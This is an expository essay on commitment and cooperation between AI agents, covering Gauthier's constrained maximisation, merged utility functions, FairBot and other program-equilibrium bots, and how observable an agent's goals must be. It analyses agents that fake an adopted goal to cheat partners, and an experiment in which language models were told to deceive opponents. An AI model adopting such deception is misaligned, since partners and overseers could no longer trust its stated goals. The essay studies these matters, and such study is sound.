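A bargain can be free of threats and lies and still give nearly all the gains to one side. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that rational people would become disposed to keep agreements with others who have the same disposition. He thought it was rational to keep only bargains that are fair or nearly so, which he called narrow compliance, rather than any bargain that leaves one better off than no deal, which he called broad compliance.

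Gauthier measured fairness by how much each party concedes, as a proportion of the most it could have gained. Suppose the builder and its partner can adjust the price to divide the gains from the machine deal in any way. Each gets 1 without a deal, and together they get 6 with one. Either could get at most 5, since the other would refuse anything below 1. If each gets 3, each has conceded 2 out of a possible gain of 4, or half. If the builder gets 1.2 and the partner 4.8, the builder has conceded 95% and the partner 5%. Gauthier's principle is to make the largest proportional concession as small as possible, which here means an equal split.

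A broadly compliant builder will keep any bargain that leaves it with more than 1, so a partner who knows this can offer terms worth only 1.2. A narrowly compliant builder would not honour those terms, so a partner who knows this has to offer better ones. But a partner who believes its offer is fair may still pay and get nothing. To deal safely with a narrowly compliant builder, the partner has to know what the builder considers fair, and the two must agree on what each would get with no deal.

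The builder can avoid some of these losses by judging fairness before it promises. It would then turn down an offer of 1.2 but honour any deal it accepted, so a partner who offered too little would lose only time. But the goal of honouring commitments won't make the builder turn down such an offer, because 1.2 is still more than 1. The builder would need a separate goal about which offers to accept.

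This also doesn't help someone who can't safely refuse, like the kidnapped prisoner. Gauthier's account covers this case because it excludes any advantage a party gained by first making the other worse off. The kidnapper created the captivity that makes his offer attractive, so a narrowly compliant prisoner would not keep the bargain.

### Adopting part of the partner's goal

Instead of valuing its promise, the builder could value what the partner wants. Suppose it gives a weight of s to the partner's payoff and 1 − s to its own. Building the machine gives each of them 3, so the builder values that outcome at 3 whatever the weight. Breach gives the builder 5 and the partner 0, so the builder values it at 5(1 − s). It keeps its word if

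3 > 5(1 − s),

which means that s must exceed 0.4.

With this goal, the builder weighs its gain from a breach against the partner's loss. A weight of two-thirds on the partner's loss deters the same breaches as a penalty of twice that loss. But the penalty applies only when the builder breaks a promise, while the weight affects everything it does. Suppose each side gets 1 if there is no deal, and the builder could still build the machine without payment, which would lower its own payoff by 2 and raise the partner's by 3, as before. The builder would end with −1 and the partner with 4. At a weight of one-half, the builder values that outcome at 1.5 and doing nothing at 1, so it builds the machine for free.

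The same is true of any weight above 0.4. Delivery costs the builder 2 and gives the partner 3 whether or not the partner has paid, so a weight that makes the builder deliver after payment also makes it deliver without payment. A partner who sees the weight has no reason to pay, and the builder ends up worse off by its original goal than if it had kept that goal. The builder can avoid this if it needs the payment to buy parts, or if the partner gives similar weight to the builder's payoff.

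Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) studied games in which everyone can cheat. Before playing, the players agree to transfer fixed proportions of their rewards to one another, which gives each a stake in the others' success. The researchers calculated the largest proportion that players could keep while cooperation remained each player's best choice whatever the others did. In their two-player prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing. The players can keep at most three-quarters of their rewards. If a lone defector got 5, they could keep at most three-fifths, so they would have to transfer 0.4 of their rewards, the same figure as in the machine deal.

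Players may need to share much more of their rewards when there are many of them. In one version of the game, defecting gains a player 1, and cooperating gives the others a total of 3, divided equally among them. With three players, each can keep at most three-fifths of their rewards. With ten, each can keep only a quarter, and with a hundred, only about 3%. But if each player's cooperation benefits just one neighbour, everyone can keep three-quarters regardless of the number of players, as long as each gives the rest to the player whose cooperation benefits them.

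Willis and colleagues assume the players have a common currency and can make binding agreements, so their scheme can't create trust where no agreement is enforceable. An agent that adopted the weights as part of its goal would have no transfers to enforce, but it would still need a common unit. If the partner's payoffs in the machine deal were ten times larger, a weight of just over one-sixteenth would be enough to make the builder keep its word. A partner could therefore get more from the builder by exaggerating its own payoffs.

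### Merging two agents into one

Two agents could go further and create a single agent that serves both. In the mailing-list post *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai (2008) suggested that two AIs could build a third that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then hand over all their information and physical assets to it. They would no longer have separate interests that could lead one to cheat the other. They would also only need to check the new AI while building it, which seemed to Dai much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. Agents that can't merge could instead rewrite themselves to pursue the same combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the change.

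Later that year, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) described two cases where this fails. In one case, one AI scores 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and the other scores 1 if at least 60% becomes staples. A merged AI that added these scores would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even by a small margin. The AI with the less likely goal would foresee this and refuse to merge. Both might agree to merge if each had an even chance of getting its way, but an agent that maximises a weighted sum of their scores never prefers such a lottery to the better of its two outcomes.

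In Dai's other case, two AIs find a locked safe. Each values the contents at 3 and is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but their combinations differ. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which is worth 2 if spent elsewhere. On its own, each AI would try its guess, because the expected value is 2.7. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance, value it at 1.35 and try neither. So the two would refuse to merge.

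Andrew Critch's *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) works out what a shared agent should do when its owners have different beliefs. If their beliefs are the same, the agent can reach a Pareto-optimal result by maximizing a fixed weighted sum of their utility functions, a theorem that Critch credits to the economist John Harsanyi. If their beliefs differ, the agent must use each owner's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that owner. It must also shift weight over time towards the owner whose beliefs better predicted what it observed, by multiplying each owner's starting weight by the probability that the owner's beliefs gave to those observations.

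*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the result with a robot that divides a cake. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each expects 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 27. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake makes Alice's weight nine times Bob's, so the robot gives her all of it. No robot with fixed weights could give both an expected 27.

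This rule also works for Dai's safe. The merged AI would judge each guess by the beliefs of the AI that made it, so it could try both guesses, as the two AIs would have done separately. For the paperclips and staples, Critch's model lets the shared agent choose between plans at random before it starts. The weights alone don't determine the odds, so the owners would have to agree on the odds too.

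When the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing and wants to change the arrangement. Critch and Russell therefore say the benefits depend on both parties remaining willing to honour the contract after its implicit bets are settled. So merging still requires commitment unless neither owner can retake control. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* raises the related difficulty that an AI humans can shut down or change seemingly couldn't merge with one they can't.

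Critch's theorem also leaves much of the bargaining unsettled. Even an agent that served only one owner would be Pareto-optimal, so the owners still have to choose starting weights that leave each of them better off than they would be without a deal. Each owner has a reason to exaggerate how well it would do alone, and may gain by misreporting its beliefs. The theorem assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

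### Choosing between the two kinds of goal

A goal of honouring commitments applies to any partner, whatever that partner wants. The builder needs to know what it promised, but not why the partner wants a machine. To share the partner's goal, it would have to learn that goal, and do the same for each new partner. With ten partners in deals like the machine deal, it would have to give each partner's goal at least two-thirds as much weight as its original goal, leaving the original with at most about 13% of the total.

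An agent that only wants to make deals gives up a lot by sharing its partners' goals, because it must then spend resources on those partners even when they have offered nothing in return. A breach penalty leaves it free to pursue its original goal wherever it has made no promise. Sharing does help when an agreement has gaps. If an agreement to build a machine doesn't mention transport, a builder that cares about its partner has less reason to exploit the omission by leaving the machine at the workshop, where the partner can't use it.

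Neither goal is clearly easier to check. A weighted sum is short to write down, but the partner must also check that the builder has correctly understood what the partner wants. With a goal of honouring commitments, the partner must examine the rules on duress, mistake, release and gaps, but can reuse that work in later deals. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* concludes that merging utility functions would suit highly transparent agents whose goals can be stated compactly and formally, and that this description fits recent AI poorly, since it has progressed mostly through training in large and complex environments. A goal of honouring commitments would be just as hard to find inside a system trained this way.

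An agent could also combine a breach penalty with some weight on its partner's payoff. If the builder gives the partner's payoff a weight of 0.1, its gain from breach falls from 2 to 1.5, so a breach penalty just above 1.5 is enough to make it deliver. At that weight, it won't build machines for free. But if careful packing lowers the builder's payoff by 0.1 and raises the partner's by 2, it will pack the machine carefully even if the agreement doesn't mention packaging.

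## How two agents bind each other

In many deals, unlike the machine deal, both sides can cheat. Suppose a pump-maker and an engine-maker agree to swap a pump for an engine. They ship on the same day, so neither can wait to see what the other does.

| | Engine-maker ships | Engine-maker withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Pump-maker ships | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Pump-maker withholds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the engine arrives, the pump-maker gets 5 by withholding the pump and 3 by shipping it. If the engine doesn't arrive, the pump-maker gets 1 by withholding and 0 by shipping. The pump-maker therefore does better by withholding either way, and so does the engine-maker. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both end up with 1.

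Suppose the pump-maker visibly adopts the goal of shipping, with a penalty of 3 for withholding. It will now ship no matter what the engine-maker does. The engine-maker sees this, withholds the engine, and gets 5. Judged by its original goal, the pump-maker gets 0, which is worse than with no deal. If both adopted the goal, both would get 3, but each would do better if only the other adopted it. Choosing whether to adopt the goal is therefore also a prisoner's dilemma.

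Unless the two merge into one agent, each needs a conditional commitment, which binds it only if the other is also bound. An obvious wording is "I will ship if you ship," but if both commit to this, they can comply either by both shipping or by neither shipping. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues point out in *A commitment folk theorem* (2010) that other combinations can be impossible to satisfy. If one player commits to doing the same as the other, and the other commits to doing the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both. Similarly, two retailers can't both keep a promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues noted in a 2007 working paper, *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, that if the retailers tried to comply by repeatedly cutting their prices, they would never finish.

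Much of the research on this problem uses computer programs instead of goals. Each player submits a program to act for it, and each program can read the other's code before choosing an action. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

### Programs that recognise their own copies

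The simplest solution is a program that compares the other program's code with its own. It ships if the two are identical and withholds otherwise. R. Preston McAfee described such a program in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, and Tennenholtz later used the idea.

If the pump-maker and the engine-maker both submit this program, the codes match and each gets 3. If the engine-maker submits anything else, the codes differ and the pump-maker's program withholds the pump. The engine-maker then gets at most 1, so it has no reason to switch. The program avoids the circle because it never asks what the other program will do, only whether two pieces of text are the same. (It needs a copy of its own code for the comparison, but programmers know how to write programs that reproduce themselves.)

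This method works only if the text of the two programs matches exactly. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Critch points out that a trivial edit to one copy, such as an added comment, makes the other defect against it. Two companies that independently wrote programs to implement the same idea would therefore get 1 each. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques." A program could carry a list of other programs to accept, but somebody would have to choose them in advance.

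### Programs that look for a proof

Barasz and colleagues studied a program called FairBot, which bases its choice on what the other program will do rather than how that program is written. FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will ship to it, ships if it finds one, and withholds otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also describe programs encoded as numbers. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never ships to a program that withholds from it.

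When two FairBots are paired, both ship, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. The reasoning again seems circular, because each ships only if it can prove that the other will. It would seem consistent for both searches to fail and for both programs to withhold.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns statements of the form "if there is a proof of P, then P is true." Löb showed that a formal system can prove such a statement about its own proofs only if it can also prove P. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case: if Peano arithmetic could prove its own consistency, it could also prove a contradiction.

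For the two FairBots, let P be the statement that both ship. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof that both ship.
2. Each FairBot will then find a proof that the other ships.
3. A FairBot that finds such a proof ships, so both ship.
4. These steps rely only on the programs' code, so the formal system can carry them out itself. It therefore proves that if there is a proof that both ship, then both ship.
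5. By Löb's theorem, the system must also be able to prove that both ship.
6. Each FairBot finds that proof and ships.

The outcome depends on whether a program looks for a proof of cooperation, as FairBot does, or a proof of withholding. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, also studied a program that ships unless it can prove that the other will withhold. Two copies of this seemingly more generous program both withhold, because the same argument now applies to the statement that both withhold. The paper also settles an open question by showing that this program ships and FairBot withholds when the two meet.

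FairBot as described here can't run on a computer, because no procedure can always determine whether a statement has a proof. In the same 2016 paper, Critch limits the search to proofs up to a certain length. He proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and it follows that two such FairBots still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked this result by computer, as part of about 159,000 lines of formal proof mostly written by AI models. But they consider the search computationally impractical, and they established what the programs would do by proving theorems, not by running them.

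Two FairBots don't need the same code or programming language, and their formal systems can differ to some extent. But each needs the other's complete code, and some truths about that code may be too hard to prove within the limit. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is one particular program, withholds if it finds one, and ships otherwise. The search fails against FairBot, so the program ships. To ship in return, FairBot must prove that this search will fail, and such a proof may be longer than any the search would check. Whether the proof fits within FairBot's limit depends on an unsolved problem in logic, so nobody knows whether FairBot would ship.

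FairBot also ships to programs that always ship, which gives it 3 when it could have had 5 by withholding. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a defect and propose PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot ships only if it can prove that the other program will ship to it and would withhold from a program that always withholds. It cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but withholds from any program that always ships.

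### Programs that simulate each other

A program could run the other program and copy its action instead of searching for a proof. But if both did this, the pump-maker's program would run the engine-maker's, which would run the pump-maker's again, and so on forever.

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a solution in 2019. His program ships without simulating the other program with a small probability, say 10%. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each run has a 10% chance of ending the chain of simulations, so the chain takes an average of ten runs. The chain ends only when a program ships without simulating, and every program above it copies that action, so both players always ship.

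Cheats can exploit the small probability of shipping outright. Against a program that always withholds, Oesterheld's program ships 10% of the time, so the cheat averages 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, still well below the 3 it could get by cooperating. If the probability were one-half, the cheat would average 3 and do as well by withholding as by cooperating. An opponent that sometimes ships at random can do better than by always cooperating whenever the program's probability of shipping outright is above one-third, so with the payoffs in the swap, that probability should be no higher than one-third.

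A program can simulate its opponent without understanding or proving anything about it, but it needs the opponent's code and enough computing power to run it, perhaps many times. The opponent must also be unable to tell a simulation from the real exchange, because otherwise it could ship in the simulation and withhold in the real exchange. In Oesterheld's set-up it can't tell, because it receives the same input in both cases.

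The table shows the pump-maker's average payoff from each of these programs against four opponents, assuming the proof searches have a high enough limit.

| Pump-maker's program | Exact copy | Same program, written differently | Always ships | Always withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-matching | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Oesterheld's program, 10% | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |

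The engine-maker might also choose a different program from this list. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that FairBot, PrudentBot and Oesterheld's own program all cooperate with one another, though PrudentBot needs a small adjustment because Oesterheld's program sometimes ships even to a program that always withholds. The copy-matching program cooperates with none of them.

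### What conditional commitments can achieve

Kalai and colleagues dealt with the circularity more generally, by changing what a commitment can depend on. In their model, each player chooses a commitment device, such as a program, a contract or a lawyer with known habits. A device can respond to the other player's device, but not to the action that device then takes. Every pair of devices must lead to a definite pair of actions.

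In one example, two divorcing spouses can each hire a flexible lawyer or a tough one. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, the lawyers cooperate, and a spouse who switches to a tough lawyer gains nothing because the other lawyer becomes aggressive too. Neither lawyer has to predict what the other will do, because knowing the other's type is enough.

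The retailers' advertisements can work in the same way. Suppose each retailer advertises a price of $500 and promises to undercut the other's advertised price by $50. Both then charge $450. The calculation stops there because each retailer's final price depends on the other's advertised price, not its final price.

Using such devices, Kalai and colleagues proved what they call a commitment folk theorem. For any game with two players and a finite number of actions, there is a set of devices that can produce any pair of average payoffs that meets two conditions:

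- Some lottery over the game's outcomes gives the players those averages.
- Each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the other did its worst.

Each such pair of payoffs is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose their devices. The commitments are voluntary, since either player can decline to use a device and play the original game.

In the swap, each party can secure 1 by withholding, so any deal that gives both at least that much is possible. One is for both to ship, giving each 3. Another is to toss a fair coin and have both ship on heads but only the engine-maker ship on tails. The pump-maker then averages 4 and the engine-maker 1.5. If the pump-maker's device accepts only this deal, the engine-maker does better by accepting it than by refusing and getting 1. This lopsided deal is therefore an equilibrium, and no other deal would be better for both. An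 equally lopsided deal in the engine-maker's favour is an equilibrium too. With a biased coin, one side could average as much as 4⅓ while the other averaged only 1.

The devices in the proof can toss the coin without a third party. Each player submits three things: a proposed plan, a number between 0 and 1, and an action to take if the plans don't match. If the plans match, the devices add the two numbers and drop any whole part. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 make 1.3, which becomes 0.3. A result below 0.5 counts as heads. As long as one player chooses its number at random, every result is equally likely whatever the other chooses, so neither can rig the toss. On tails, the engine-maker would rather not ship, but its device has already committed it to shipping. If the engine-maker adopted a goal instead of using a device, a breach penalty above 1 would be enough to make it ship on tails, because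 it would gain only 1 by withholding.

Agents can also use a shared lottery to reach deals that are impossible if they randomise separately. Suppose two players can each claim an item. A player who claims it alone gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both claim it, each gets 2, and if neither does, both get nothing. If each claims at random with the same probability, each averages at most 3.125, because sometimes both claim and sometimes neither does. If they use one coin to decide who claims it, each averages 5. Tennenholtz's earlier theorem about programs covered only separate randomisation.

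The theorem shows which deals are possible but not which one the players will choose. If the pump-maker proposes the lopsided coin toss and the engine-maker proposes that both always ship, their plans don't match and each gets 1. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a real estate office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They think the players could coordinate by talking first. But the players may disagree about which deal is best, and each may use threats to get its way.

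Making no deal is also an equilibrium. If the engine-maker submits a program that always withholds, the pump-maker can do no better than withhold too. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program, including FairBot. Kinds that earned more than average became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation, even though universal defection was also an equilibrium. With a different set of ten programs, 97.5% of populations ended in full cooperation. This suggests that mutual defection may be easy to escape when programs can read each other, but the result depends on which programs are available. The programs chose only between cooperating and defecting, so the simulations did not test how parties would divide the gains.

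### When one side knows something the other doesn't

So far, both parties have known what every outcome is worth to the other. Suppose instead that a machine costs its builder either 1 or 4 to make, and only the builder knows which. The parties would like to set a price of 2 if the cost is low and 5 if it is high, so that the builder earns 1 either way. But a builder whose cost is low could claim it is high and earn 4. A commitment to pay according to the builder's cost doesn't help if the buyer can't find out what it is.

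In 2013, Françoise Forges extended the folk theorem to games with private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, explain that her theorem adds a condition called incentive compatibility, which means that no player can do better by acting as if its private information were different. The two-price deal does not meet this condition.

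In DiGiovanni and Clifton's own model, players can prove what they know, and their devices can make that disclosure depend on the other players' devices. This removes the incentive-compatibility condition. Players can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could expect if the others withheld their information and punished it as severely as possible. In the machine deal, the buyer's device could pay 5 only if the builder proved that its costs were high.

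In that case the builder wouldn't need a conditional device, because it could open its books. But sometimes proving one thing also reveals information that the other side can exploit. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt an example of two countries on the verge of war over territory. One country has a strong army, but its rival thinks the army is probably weak and so offers too little land. The strong country could avoid war by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point that the rival could attack. So it keeps them out, and the countries fight. With a conditional device, the strong country could admit inspectors only if the rival was already committed to offering a fair split and leaving the weak point alone.

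DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that nobody can fake this kind of proof. They present the model as an upper limit on what very transparent agents could achieve, and say that current systems don't have these abilities.

### Reading a goal instead of a program

An agent with an adopted goal can avoid the circle as the flexible lawyers did, by making its commitment depend on the other agent's goal instead of the other agent's action. Suppose the pump-maker and the engine-maker both adopt a penalty of 3 for withholding. The penalty could apply only if the other party ships, or only if the other party has the same goal. The table shows what each of the pump-maker's options is worth to it, including any penalty.

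| Pump-maker's choice | If the engine-maker ships | If the engine-maker withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | 3 | 0 |
| Withhold, penalty depends on the other's action | 2 | 1 |
| Withhold, penalty depends on the other's goal | 2 | −2 |

If the penalty depends on the engine-maker's action, the pump-maker will ship only if it thinks the engine-maker is more than 50% likely to ship. The engine-maker reasons the same way, so mutual doubt can still stop the deal. If the penalty depends on the engine-maker's goal, the pump-maker prefers to ship regardless of what it expects the engine-maker to do. The engine-maker does too, so both ship and each ends up with 3.

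This wording also makes it safe to adopt the goal first. If the engine-maker never adopts it, the pump-maker withholds without penalty and gets 1 as before. But the pump-maker does take on a new risk, because if the engine-maker has the goal but its engine burns in a fire, the pump-maker may ship and get nothing back, unless the goal makes an exception for such accidents.

Requiring "the same goal" has the same weakness as programs that recognise only exact copies of themselves, because two agents may describe or represent equivalent goals differently. Each agent needs to recognise any goal that would make the other ship, which is closer to what FairBot does.

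A goal can cover situations that a program's author never thought of. Suppose the port closes on the day of the swap. A program written only to send the pump through that port will fail, but an agent that wants to honour its commitments can look for another route or work out an alternative with the engine-maker.

This flexibility also means that a goal determines behaviour less exactly than code does. Two agents with the same goal may act differently because they have different beliefs or make different mistakes. The pump-maker might misread the engine-maker's goal, or wrongly conclude that it has been released from the deal. FairBot's code determines what it will do once it finds a proof, and step 3 of the argument from Löb's theorem depends on this. To make the same step from an agent's goal, one would also have to know that the agent will draw the right conclusion and act on it.

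Kalai and colleagues left for future work a similar case, in which a device only narrows its owner's options and the owner chooses among the rest. A goal of honouring commitments works much like this. Duclaux and colleagues prove a related limit for programs. If both players can change what their programs do without the other noticing, the only equilibria left are those of the original game, so neither party ships.

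### Agents that learn

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical parameters rather than a short rule that another agent could read. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, studied a much simpler case in which a single number represents each player. A player is more likely to cooperate when its own number is higher, and also when the other player's number is higher. The researchers varied the strength of this second effect. Each player then adjusted its own number in small steps to increase its payoff.

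With the payoffs from the swap, suppose each player starts with a 50% chance of shipping. If the pump-maker raises its number slightly, it becomes more likely to ship. Shipping lowers its payoff by 2 when the engine-maker ships and by 1 when the engine-maker doesn't, or 1.5 on average. But the engine-maker also becomes more likely to ship in response, and its shipping raises the pump-maker's payoff by 3 when the pump-maker ships and by 4 when the pump-maker withholds, or 3.5 on average. The pump-maker therefore gains if the engine-maker's chance of shipping rises by more than 1.5/3.5, or three-sevenths, as much as its own. Todorov and colleagues derive a formula that gives the same threshold.

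This shows only which way the players move at first. Todorov and colleagues also ran a version in which the players had to learn how strongly to respond to each other. When they began by not responding at all, they didn't reliably learn to cooperate. They could read each other, but to cooperate reliably they also had to act on what they read.

Language models can write programs for other models to read. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models understand such programs. They collected 239 programs that people had written for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time, and 84.2% of the time when the comments were removed and all the names in the code were replaced with meaningless ones. Models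 did worse on programs that made random choices. This test is easier than the problem FairBot faces, because the opponent always cooperates and doesn't read code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other, using the same payoffs as in the swap. Each contest had ten stages. At each stage, both players wrote a program, and the two programs played ten rounds. Each program could read its opponent's current code, and before writing the next one, each player saw its opponent's last program and the results so far. The researchers told some players simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to use deception where it helped. They ran every pairing ten times.

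The players that had instructions not to exploit anyone lost some ground to the other two types, but only a moderate amount. Programs made the most use of their opponent's code in the first stage and much less afterwards. Over time they became simpler, and many turned into versions of tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. The players still reacted to each other when they rewrote their programs. GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a judge, found that only 9.9% of programs after the first stage had no link to the opponent's previous one. (This figure also includes a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid.)

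Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to calculate which types of player would spread in a population. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative players was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the coin game, the players that simply maximised their payoff took over.

These experiments show that language models can write programs that respond to one another, but not that they can use code to make binding commitments. In a ten-round game, a program can reward or punish what its opponent did earlier, so players can cooperate without reading any code. A better test would use a single round, as in the swap, where each program has to choose whether to cooperate without any earlier moves to respond to.

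In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model repeatedly rewrite a program in response to its opponent's code, using payoffs and software test results as feedback. They tried this on coordination games and a cooperative food-gathering task. Players in such games mainly need to match each other's actions, so they have less reason to cheat than the pump-maker and the engine-maker do.

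## How reliably others must be able to see the goal

A promisor that visibly adopts the goal of honouring its commitments ends the promise game with 3, judged by its original goal. A mimic, which only appears to have adopted the goal, takes the money, builds nothing and ends with 5. This is the best result a promisor can get, so any promisor that could fake the goal easily and perfectly would do so. Partners would expect this and refuse to deal with any promisor.

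The partner therefore needs evidence that is hard for a mimic to produce. It can be imperfect, and how good it must be depends on the stakes and on what the partner does when unsure.

### Two thresholds in the promise game

Suppose the partner trusts by default and refuses only if it sees that the goal is missing. Let v stand for observability, the probability that others correctly see what an agent's goals are. An honest promisor, one that really has adopted the goal, always gets its deal and ends with 3. The partner catches a mimic with probability v, which leaves the mimic with 1. Otherwise the mimic gets 5, so on average it gets

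v × 1 + (1 − v) × 5 = 5 − 4v.

Adopting the goal is better if 3 is more than 5 − 4v, so observability (v) must exceed one-half. The threshold rises with the promisor's gain from breach. If breach were worth 21 instead of 5, a mimic would average 21 − 20v, and observability would have to exceed 90%. Agents may therefore see each other well enough to make small deals but not large ones.

A more cautious partner trusts nobody until they pass a test. Let h be the chance that an honest promisor passes and m the chance that a mimic does. Anyone who fails gets no deal and ends with 1. Passing adds 2 for the honest promisor and 4 for the mimic, so they average 1 + 2h and 1 + 4m. Honesty gives the higher average if h is more than twice m.

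| Honest promisor passes | Mimic passes | Honest promisor's average | Mimic's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 2.98 | 3.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Faking does worse than honesty in the first row and better in the second, though the honest promisor does equally well in both. The third row shows that passing nearly every honest promisor doesn't help if half the mimics also pass. In the last row, the test rejects most honest promisors, which prevents many good deals, but honesty is still the better choice because the test also rejects nine mimics in ten.

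As before, the partner should pay if its chance of getting the machine exceeds one-third. Here that is the chance that the promisor's goal is real, which depends on how common honest promisors are as well as on the test result. If the test passes 90% of honest promisors and 30% of mimics, and 20 promisors in 100 are honest, then 18 honest promisors and 24 mimics pass. A promisor that passes is honest with a probability of 18 in 42, or 43%, so the partner pays. If only 10 in 100 were honest, 9 honest promisors and 27 mimics would pass, and the partner would refuse them all because the probability would be only 25%. With this test, the partner should pay a promisor that passes only if more than one promisor in seven is honest.

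The first few promisors to adopt the goal may therefore gain nothing from it, even with a good test. They also lose nothing, since they get 1 either way, but they would be worse off in a deal where the other side could cheat them.

### Gauthier's partly transparent agents

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier worked out when it would be rational to be disposed to keep fair agreements with like-minded people in a population where some people cheat. He called those with this disposition constrained maximisers, and those who break any agreement when they would gain by it straightforward maximisers. If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, constrained maximisers would do better, because nobody would make agreements with straightforward maximisers. Gauthier accepted that real people are only "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guesswork but not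 with certainty.

Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, sets out Gauthier's calculation for this case. It puts the value of cheating a cooperator at 1 and the value of being the victim at 0. The other symbols are:

- u″ is the value of mutual cooperation.
- u′ is the value of no cooperation, which is less than u″.
- r is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.
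- p is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a constrained maximiser fails to recognise a straightforward one, who does recognise it and cheats.

Both types start from u′, which they get if nothing comes of a meeting. A constrained maximiser meets another with probability r, and with probability p they cooperate, which adds u″ − u′. It meets a straightforward maximiser with probability 1 − r, and with probability q it loses the u′ it would have had. Its expected value is

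u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′.

A straightforward maximiser gains 1 − u′ whenever it cheats someone, and this happens with probability rq. Its expected value is

u′ + rq(1 − u′).

Setting the first above the second, cancelling u′ and dividing by rq(u″ − u′) gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].

The first term on the right compares the gain from cheating with the gain from cooperating. The second term is the loss from being cheated, which grows as constrained maximisers become rarer.

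Dividing the swap's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 by 5 puts them on this scale, with u″ equal to 0.6 and u′ equal to 0.2. The condition becomes p/q > 2 + 0.5(1 − r)/r. If nearly everyone is a constrained maximiser, p has to be about twice q, much like the ratio of two between pass rates in the promise game. The ratio has to exceed 2.5 if half the population are constrained maximisers, and 6.5 if only a tenth are.

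Suppose p is 0.8 and q is 0.3, a ratio of about 2.7. The table gives each type's average in the original units.

| Share of constrained maximisers | Constrained maximiser | Straightforward maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| 25% | 1.18 | 1.30 |
| 50% | 1.65 | 1.60 |

When constrained maximisers make up 10% of the population, they do worse than if they never dealt with anyone. The two types do equally well when that share is three-sevenths, or about 43%. An agent choosing its disposition would choose to cheat below that share and to cooperate above it. A population could therefore remain entirely cheating or entirely cooperative, though every member would prefer the latter.

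This is a difficulty for Gauthier, who wanted to show that constraint is rational for anyone. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds accidental exploitation to the calculation and examines which values translucency can take, but still finds the improved argument defective as an account of strategic choice. The argument can work for a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers, because for that actor r is a fact about the world, as the formula assumes. But if everyone else is also choosing a disposition, r depends on their choices, and each of them needs to know r before choosing.

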